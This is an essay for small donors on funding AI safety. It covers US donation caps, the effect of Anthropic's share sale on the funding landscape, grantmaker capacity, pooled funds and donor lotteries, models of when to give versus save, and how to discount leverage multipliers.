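Small donors have an unusual role in US politics because the law limits what large funders can give. Private foundations cannot fund election campaigns, and an individual, however rich, can give a candidate no more than $7,000. A thousand people giving the maximum can provide $7 million. The cap does not apply to donations to outside groups such as Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

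Lobbying organisations can take large sums, but gifts to those set up mainly to lobby are not tax-deductible. For a donor who pays tax at 35%, giving $10,000 to a charity costs the same as giving $6,500 to a lobbying group, so the lobbying group has to do about 1.5 times as much good per dollar to be the better choice.

A critic of the large funders argued in 2025 that they could easily be biased towards research over advocacy. By the critic's count, the United States had about three AI governance researchers for every advocate, so many sound proposals had nobody to draft them as bills or take them to Congress. Grantmaking teams had about four people with an academic style of thinking for each one with a background in advocacy, and the critic suspected that the teams favoured what they understood. The large funders also had no written criteria for scoring most governance grants, which made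 such a bias hard to detect. The critic sent them the argument before publishing it, and they corrected some details without changing the main point.

The critic had run an advocacy group that depended on these funders, and so had a stake in the answer. A ratio of three to one also doesn't show that the next advocate would achieve more than the next researcher, since a badly judged campaign can turn a party against the subject. But the missing criteria are a weakness whichever side is right, because a donor cannot infer much from a large funder's refusal to support advocacy if the funder never wrote down what good advocacy would look like.

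Anthropic has since given $40 million to Public First Action, as of November 2026, and by March its employees had given about $400,000 to the campaigns of four politicians who back AI safety laws. Advocates who agree with Anthropic on regulation are probably less short of money than they were, but those who want to stop the company from building more powerful models can expect little of this money.

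### What Anthropic's wealth changes

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 at a price that valued it at about $1.5 trillion. Its seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their holdings, worth $112 billion at that price. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that Anthropic described these pledges in its filing as revocable and not legally binding. A separate estimate put the company's new Public Benefit Fund, employees' pledged shares and the company's match on those shares at $156 billion in total, based on a price of $95 a share. Within days, a fall in the share price had reduced that total by $12 billion.

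Nobody knows how much of this will go to AI safety. The company's early commitments include $50 million for charities around San Francisco, $200 million to study and address AI's effects on jobs, and $150 million for a fellowship that places young workers in non-profits. Coefficient Giving was on track to give away $2 billion across all its causes in 2026, according to *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026). Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith that he had "basically no idea" what Anthropic's donors would add.

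One estimate from before the share sale put the total available for AI safety at nearly $100 billion, mostly from Anthropic. Another well-informed guess was $40 billion. Non-profits in the field were spending about $1 billion a year. The person who made the higher estimate thought that doubling this spending would roughly halve the value of the next dollar, as the logarithmic model of safety spending implies. Todd's case of a newcomer with $10 billion applies here, though the new money may be several times that amount.

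The money is useful only if someone can decide where it should go. AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) quotes Kumar Garg, who matches funders with scientific projects, saying that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard". In late 2025 Coefficient Giving had three people assessing technical safety grants, and each handled about $47 million that year. At that rate, it would take more than 200 people to spend $10 billion a year. Estimates of the number of people doing serious work of this kind, across all funders, ranged from 30 to 60. A grantmaker at the Effective Institutions Project, another of Barnes's recommendations, had seen Coefficient Giving reject or delay promising proposals because it lacked staff.

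Not everyone agrees that there is a shortage of grantmakers. Sceptics point out that about 1,400 people work on AI safety and there are 50 grantmakers, or one for every 28 people, many of whom work for companies or governments and need no grants. A Coefficient Giving employee replied that 1,400 was probably too low, and that the slow part of the job was finding people and helping them start new organisations. If so, the shortage mostly affects new groups. A funder can quickly make one large grant to an established organisation, as Coefficient Giving did with $36 million for Redwood Research in November 2025, but it can't help start fifty small organisations in the same time.

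New wealth on this scale makes some smaller gifts nearly redundant. For a well-known research group that Anthropic's donors like, displacement becomes more likely, and the freed money does less good because funders have more than they can find grants for. With *p* at 90% and *r* at 40%, the $100,000 gift in the first example falls in value from $86,000 to $46,000. These percentages are invented, but *p* would rise and *r* would fall. The effect also depends on when the donor gives, because most of the shares cannot be sold or given away before spring 2027.

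Smaller gifts keep more of their value at organizations that cannot take Anthropic's money. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies, their executives or people it works with directly on major decisions about risk. It has turned down donations to protect its impartiality. Epoch AI, which tracks progress in the field, does accept money from AI companies. In March 2026, FAR AI had no published policy on gifts from AI companies' employees. It tests those companies' models, so a donor considering Barnes's recommendation should ask FAR AI whether it accepts such gifts.

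Coefficient Giving's money also has some connection to Anthropic. Moskovitz was an early investor in the company, although he and Tuna moved their stake into a non-profit in 2025 to avoid profiting from it. The director of PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI, has accused Coefficient Giving of serving Anthropic's interests by refusing to fund her group. Transformer, which reported the accusation, gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving. The accusation is hard to prove, since a funder could also decline because it expects the campaign to fail. Whatever the motive, a group like this has few rich backers, so a donation from someone who agrees with its aims would replace very little money that others would have given.

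Todd expected in 2025 that new donors would cover the most pressing funding gaps within a couple of years. One of the new donors he named, the Navigation Fund, had already increased its grants from $4 million in its first year to more than $60 million in 2025. A donor using his list now should check whether each gap still needs funding.

### A pooled fund or one's own choice

For most people, finding such gaps takes more time than it is worth. Suppose a donor could earn $50 an hour and give it away. Twenty hours of research would then cost $1,000 in lost donations. Someone giving $100,000 recovers this if the research makes the gift 1% better, but a $700 gift would have to become more than twice as good. Longview, which advises donors on AI and other catastrophic risks, runs a pooled fund called the Emerging Challenges Fund for people like the second donor. According to Longview, the fund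 received $1.5 million from 2,171 donors in 2025, an average of about $690 each.

The staff of a pooled fund also know more about displacement than an outsider can, because they talk to other funders and hear who has applied where. They can act quickly too. Longview says it can make urgent grants within days. According to Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Risks Fund*, the fund reviews its grants every quarter but can pay out sooner in an urgent case, and it takes nothing from donations for staff or overheads.

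The Global Catastrophic Risks Fund does not deal only with AI, so it does not suit a donor who wants every dollar to go to that cause. Donors may also want to check how much unspent money a fund holds, because if it has more than its staff can place, a new gift will have to wait. Founders Pledge reports that its whole programme on catastrophic risks took in $10.8 million in 2025, but that total includes members' direct gifts and a separate fund that invests for the distant future, so it does not show how much the Global Catastrophic Risks Fund has to spend.

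Pooled funds can neglect the same kinds of work as large funders. Longview's fund picks projects whose benefits are easy to explain to many kinds of donor, which tends to exclude politically sensitive work. If a donor has an unusual view of the risk, a pooled fund will spend their money according to a view closer to the average. Donors who want to support a campaign for a pause in AI development, or a candidate for Congress, will usually have to give directly.

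The largest donors can get good advice most easily. Coefficient Giving's advisory service is for people giving at least $250,000 a year, and Todd suggested in 2021 that people giving $10 million or more consider hiring a researcher. He recommended that those giving between $100,000 and $2 million spend a day or two each month researching one chosen area. In *Advisors for Smaller Major Donors?*, jefftk knew of no service for people who give perhaps $20,000 to $100,000 a year, many of whom have demanding jobs. One remedy is a donor lottery, in which, for example, twenty people put in $5,000 each and a randomly chosen winner decides where the whole $100,000 goes. Each person still directs $5,000 on average, but only the winner has to do the research. jefftk doubted that he would want to take the time even if he won.

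A donor without the time for this can give to a pooled fund by default, and give directly when they know something the fund's staff do not, such as the ability of a former colleague who is starting a project. An Open Philanthropy employee had a similar plan for personal donations after seeing many good projects that the organisation could not fund, or could not fund fast enough.

Before giving directly, the donor should ask the charity which large funders it has approached and what they replied. The answers may not be candid. Two funders who like the same charity each have a reason to hide their plans and let the other pay, and the charity has a reason to play down what it expects from either. But the charity can show the donor a letter in which a funder turned it down or gave it half of what it asked for.

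## When to give, and how to value leverage

Patient philanthropy means investing money now in order to give more later. Barnes discussed it at the end of his September 2024 interview with the Future of Life Institute. *How the patient philanthropy and global catastrophic risks funds work together* (Ruhl and Barnes, 2022) compares two Founders Pledge funds that both aim to reduce large-scale risks to humanity, and presents them as complementary. The Global Catastrophic Risks Fund gives on a rolling basis, while the Patient Philanthropy Fund is an experiment in investing to give.

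According to Founders Pledge's *Patient Philanthropy Fund*, the fund has about $3.2 million invested, and the best time to spend it may be years, decades or even centuries away. Until then, it makes one small grant a year to stay in practice. In September 2025 it gave $5,393 to METR, partly for research on the length of tasks AI systems can complete, which helps people judge how much time is left to prepare.

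That pace is hard to reconcile with Barnes's 2024 guide, which forecast advanced AI within a couple of decades and possibly within a few years. If the shorter forecast is right, the emergency the fund is saving for may already have begun. When Barnes announced the guide, he recommended only recipients that spend money now and did not mention the patient fund.

### When waiting pays

Suppose a donor invests $100,000 at 7% a year. After five years it will have grown to about $140,000. If *p* is the probability that the money then comes too late to matter, waiting is worth $140,000 × (1 − *p*) on average. This is less than the value of giving now if *p* is above about 29%, which is equivalent to a risk of 6.5% in each year.

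A later dollar may also do more or less good than a dollar today. If it does 80% as much good, the threshold falls from 29% to 11%. If it does 50% more, the threshold rises to 52%.

Some opportunities disappear, most obviously in politics, since money given in 2028 cannot affect the 2026 elections. Others take a long time to produce results. An advocate of faster giving argued in 2026 that organisations ideally need years to earn policymakers' trust, and that new researchers need time before they are useful. Work on global resilience, one of Barnes's four areas, can also be slow. Denkenberger, a forum commenter, gave the examples of growing plants in simulated nuclear-winter conditions and building pilot factories.

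Early grants can also help a field to grow. If $50,000 starts an organisation that a large funder later expands, it can do more good than the same money invested in shares and donated later. But waiting gives donors more evidence, and someone who held back in 2024 could see by 2026 which of Barnes's four recommended organisations had produced clear results.

Some donors who wait will never give. In 2025 Founders Pledge added investment options to its donor-advised funds, accounts in which a donor sets money aside for charity and chooses the recipients later. Members can now grow the money tax-free while they decide. Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford, criticised such accounts in Asterisk's July 2026 discussion *What should we do about all this AI money?* US law requires no minimum payout from them, and the firms that run them earn fees on whatever stays invested. Alexander Berger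 of Coefficient Giving replied that on average they pay out around 20% a year. Reich answered that, even with that average, people can leave some accounts untouched for a lifetime. Waiting stops being worthwhile when the annual risk reaches 6.5%, and a 3% chance each year that the donor loses interest is nearly half of that.

A donor can also spread gifts over time. In *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines*, Dickens (2026) worked out a schedule for donating his own savings from a job at a technology startup. He assumed that money stops mattering after the singularity, the point at which AI transforms the world, and he wanted to give equal amounts each year until then. If the singularity were certain to come in five years, he would give 20% of the starting sum each year. If it were certain to come in ten, he would give 10%. If the two dates were equally likely, he would split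 the money between the plans, giving 15% a year for five years and 5% a year for the next five. With a full range of possible dates and a median of seven years, he should give around 20% in the first year and less in each later year. He would recalculate before every gift.

Dickens left out investment returns, and a reader objected that funds betting on AI might earn 50–100% a year. At 50%, $100,000 becomes about $760,000 in five years, and waiting is better unless the chance of being too late exceeds 87%. Dickens generally assumes 5% after inflation, which lowers the threshold to 22%. He replied that a few years of exceptional returns are no reason to expect more, because other investors have seen them too and prices have probably adjusted. The reader had also suggested that AI and related industries might grow from 3% of the world's capital to nearly all of it, a thirtyfold gain over about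 a decade. That is roughly 40% a year, which is below the reader's range of 50–100%.

### A spending plan for the whole field

A more elaborate model from 2022 calculates the best spending schedule for the field as a whole. In the model, a single funder starts with $4 billion, which is all the money for reducing risk from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. Each year the funder decides how much to spend on safety research and how much on influence over AI developers. Unspent money earns a return that starts at 20% a year and declines towards 8.5%. Spending has diminishing returns, so doubling the research budget produces only 23% more progress that year, and doubling the budget for influence produces 15% more.

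Research and influence together determine how prepared the world is. The chance that AGI goes well rises slowly with preparedness at first, then steeply, then slowly again. The funder chooses the schedule that maximises

*U* = ∫ *Q*(*t*) *p*(*t*) e<sup>−*dt*</sup> d*t*,

where *p*(*t*) is the probability density of AGI arriving at time *t*, *Q*(*t*) is the chance of success if it arrives then, and *d* is a discount rate for other disasters that would make the work useless.

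The best schedule was to spend roughly 25–35% of the money each year up to 2030 if the median date for AGI was 2030, 8–18% if it was 2040, and 5–15% if it was 2050. The field was then spending an estimated 3% a year at most. The schedule mattered much more when AGI was expected early. Compared with spending a constant 4% a year, the best schedule did 39% better when AGI was expected around 2030 and the safety problem was of medium difficulty, but less than 2% better when AGI was expected around 2050 and the problem was hard.

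One commenter thought the 2% discount rate was far too high, since it was meant to cover only disasters unrelated to AI. At that rate, success in 2100 counts for about a fifth as much as success in 2022. A lower rate favours slower spending, but the difference matters mainly to people who expect AGI late in the century. Over five years, a 2% rate reduces the value of success by only about 10%, and a 0.5% rate by about 2%.

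Another commenter made the more damaging criticism that a single funder's best schedule may be the wrong guide when several funders react to one another. The commenter also found that the model's value for spending after a late warning of AGI depended on whether money was measured in dollars or millions of dollars, which is plainly an error. One of the model's builders replied that the main results assumed no such late spending. The commenter still considered the exact figures unreliable, but thought the model was largely on the right track for someone who controlled the whole budget.

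A smaller donor should not copy these percentages. Suppose the field ought to spend 20% a year and large funders spend 3%. An extra dollar then does more good now than later. Giving away $100,000 would not change that, so someone with that amount to give should give all of it now. If large funders were spending too fast, the same person should save all of it.

The field probably still spends too slowly by this standard. Non-profits working on AI safety spend about $1 billion a year, and the lowest estimate of the money that may become available is $40 billion. That is ten times the model's starting sum, and the model's best schedule spent at a much higher rate when it started with that much. However, much of the new wealth is in shares that the owners cannot yet sell.

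### Saving until AI can do the research

In July 2026 Will MacAskill and Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought made a case for spending most philanthropic money during an intelligence explosion, a period when AI advances extremely fast because it is speeding up AI research. Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?* summarises their reasons. They think investments could plausibly grow 10 to 100 times because markets have not priced in what AI will do. A shortage of good staff also limits how fast charities can grow today. AI systems that can fully replace human workers would remove that limit, and donors could direct them to research on biodefence, computer security or the inner workings of AI.

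If money grows tenfold, waiting is better unless the chance of being too late exceeds 90%. MacAskill and Davidson also noted that new donors might crowd out the savings and that a donor's values might change over a long wait, though handing the money irrevocably to an independent foundation would guard against the second risk. MacAskill worried that the argument for waiting might fail if giving well on a large scale depends on lessons that people can learn only one after another in the real world.

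Forethought considers the case much weaker for small donors. One likely reason is that, in MacAskill's view, donors could already spend perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars a year well. Someone with $100,000 can give it all to the best opportunities without running out of them, as someone with $10 billion soon would. Small donors may also miss the highest returns, because the specialist AI funds that Dickens's reader had in mind are hard to join unless you are very wealthy.

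MacAskill estimated in a draft that a large donor might want to give away 5% of their philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. In *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, written on behalf of the funding platform Manifund, Carol N (2026) argued for 30–50%, because people who made their money in AI will soon start giving and their wealth is growing as fast as any AI investment. A donor with $1 billion might supply half of a year's philanthropic funding now. If all AI wealth grew tenfold, the donor would have $10 billion, but others might be giving $1 trillion a year.

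In the logarithmic model of safety spending, where the next dollar adds *k*/*S*, waiting does more good only if the donor's money grows faster than the field's annual spending *S*. On Carol N's figures, the donor's money grows 10 times and total giving about 500 times, so the later gift does a fiftieth as much good. Those figures are extreme because they include $100 billion a year of new giving even before the tenfold growth, whereas Berger discussed an estimate of $40 billion for all causes and considered it highly uncertain. But if the donor's money doubles while spending on AI safety rises from $1 billion to $10 billion, waiting still reduces the value of the gift by four fifths.

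Cheap AI labour does not change this result. If AI lets each dollar buy *a* times as much research, the total benefit becomes *k* log(*aS*), or *k* log *a* + *k* log *S*. The total rises by *k* log *a*, but the next dollar still adds only *k*/*S*, because the cheap labour has already done the easier work. Forethought's case therefore depends on returns that decline more slowly than *k*/*S*, or on valuable work that nobody can buy today.

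The two sides also seem to want different things. Carol N explained that MacAskill expects humanity's future to vary enormously in quality even if we survive, so he puts more weight on reaching the best futures than on preventing extinction. How to reach them may be clearer once the intelligence explosion has started. Barnes bases his case to donors on the risk of catastrophe, and someone who gives for that reason has less reason to wait. Denkenberger replied to Carol N by quoting the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who expected late donations to achieve little in any case, because humanity would either have already lost or be winning with abundant funding.

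MacAskill thought the best grants today would often be those that let donors give more, faster and more effectively when the crucial time comes. Carol N agreed, and thought most ordinary grants already do this, because new organisations need time to find out what works and funders need practice.

A small donor can make such grants before most of the money from Anthropic arrives. At first the new donors will mostly choose among existing organisations, so whoever starts one now can influence where much larger sums go. The new money may also arrive slowly. The historian Benjamin Soskis told the Associated Press that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe", although he expects AI donors to act with more urgency. If others give slowly, a later gift would be more useful, but it would come too late for an organisation that had closed in the meantime.

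### What the forecasts change

Forecasts from late 2026 differ widely. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave a provisional 65% chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a discussion published by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation. Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029.

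Whether these dates favour giving now depends on what happens to the value of money afterwards. At a 7% annual return, waiting about a year loses if the chance of the gift becoming useless is above about 6.5%. On Legg's figure of 65%, the chance exceeds that threshold if AGI's arrival would have more than a one-in-ten chance of making the gift useless (65% × 10% = 6.5%).

Erdil's median, by contrast, favors waiting. At 7%, $100,000 would grow to about $258,000 by 2040. Even if money became worthless after full automation, a 50% chance of spending it in time would give it an expected value of $129,000, assuming that a dollar in 2040 does as much good as one today. But Erdil's 20% chance of an early explosion counts against a short wait. Over two years the money would grow by only 14%, so if the explosion made it worthless, waiting until 2029 would reduce its expected value to about $92,000.

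MacAskill and Davidson take early AGI seriously but still favour saving, because they expect money to be useful during the transition. In *Do short AI timelines demand short Giving timelines?*, a forum discussion from 2025, one contributor guessed that capital would probably stop being useful, so donors should give more aggressively. A donor who has a small amount to give and cannot decide between these views has good reason to give most of it soon, because today's opportunities can absorb the money and the donor gives up only an ordinary return.

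### What a multiplier is worth

Donors can also try to influence how other people spend their money or time. Leverage is the amount of money or effort redirected this way per dollar donated. If a $100,000 campaign raises the chance of a $50 million government programme by one percentage point, it redirects $500,000 on average, or five dollars for every dollar spent. An adviser who costs $100,000 a year and redirects $500,000 of clients' giving has the same leverage. Recruitment mostly redirects effort, for example when a $10,000 course persuades someone to spend a career on AI safety.

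Barnes offered a rough calculation of this kind in a forum comment about the EA Infrastructure Fund. He warned readers to be suspicious of such calculations and said funders should often discount the multiplier significantly. He still believed that some version of the argument held for a number of the projects the fund supports.

The discount can be large. Suppose $10,000 given to an adviser moves $50,000 to AI safety, but 60% of that would have gone there anyway, so only $20,000 is additional. If the adviser's choices do 70% as much good per dollar as the organisation the donor would have funded directly, that $20,000 is worth $14,000, and the multiplier falls from 5 to 1.4. It drops below 1 if more than 71% of the money would have moved anyway.

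Even 1.4 may be too high, because the people who gave the additional $20,000 might have given it to charity anyway. If they would otherwise have spent it on holidays, good causes lose nothing. But if they would have given it to a charity that does half as much good per dollar as the donor's first choice, the adviser has only raised the value of each dollar from 50% to 70% of what the first choice would achieve. The gain is then $4,000, and the donor would have done more good by giving the $10,000 directly.

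Founders Pledge reports that in 2025 it moved $31.10 to charities for every $1 donated to it, and directed $16.90 to its own high-impact recommendations. The second figure is more relevant to a donor who trusts those recommendations. With the invented discounts of 60% and 70%, it falls to about $4.70, still well above $1. But members have already pledged to give, so a new donation to Founders Pledge cannot have caused all of their later gifts. These figures are also averages over the whole organisation, so they do not show what the next dollar would add. It might pay for an adviser who recruits new members, or for a better service to members who would have given the same amount to the same charities anyway.

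Leverage also takes time. Suppose a donation to train researchers has a multiplier of 1.4, but its benefits arrive after five years. The calculation is the same as for $100,000 growing to $140,000, so the donation is worth less in expectation than a direct gift now if there is more than a 29% chance that the benefits come too late. Donors who expect AGI soon should therefore be wary of long training programmes, even those with high multipliers.

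Several organisations can claim credit for the same donation. Suppose a donor hears about AI risk from a campaign, takes advice from a charity and gives $100,000 through a pooled fund. If the campaign, the charity and the fund each spent $10,000 on this donor, each can report a multiplier of 10. Together they claim $300,000, but the donor gave only $100,000, so the true multiplier on their combined $30,000 is about 3.3.

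If the gift depended on all three organisations, each is right that its own $10,000 made a difference of $100,000. A donor deciding whether to fund one of the three, when the other two are already funded, can use the multiplier of 10, but a donor paying for all three should use 3.3. Donors can ask an organisation which other groups helped to secure the gifts it counts, and whether those groups count them too.
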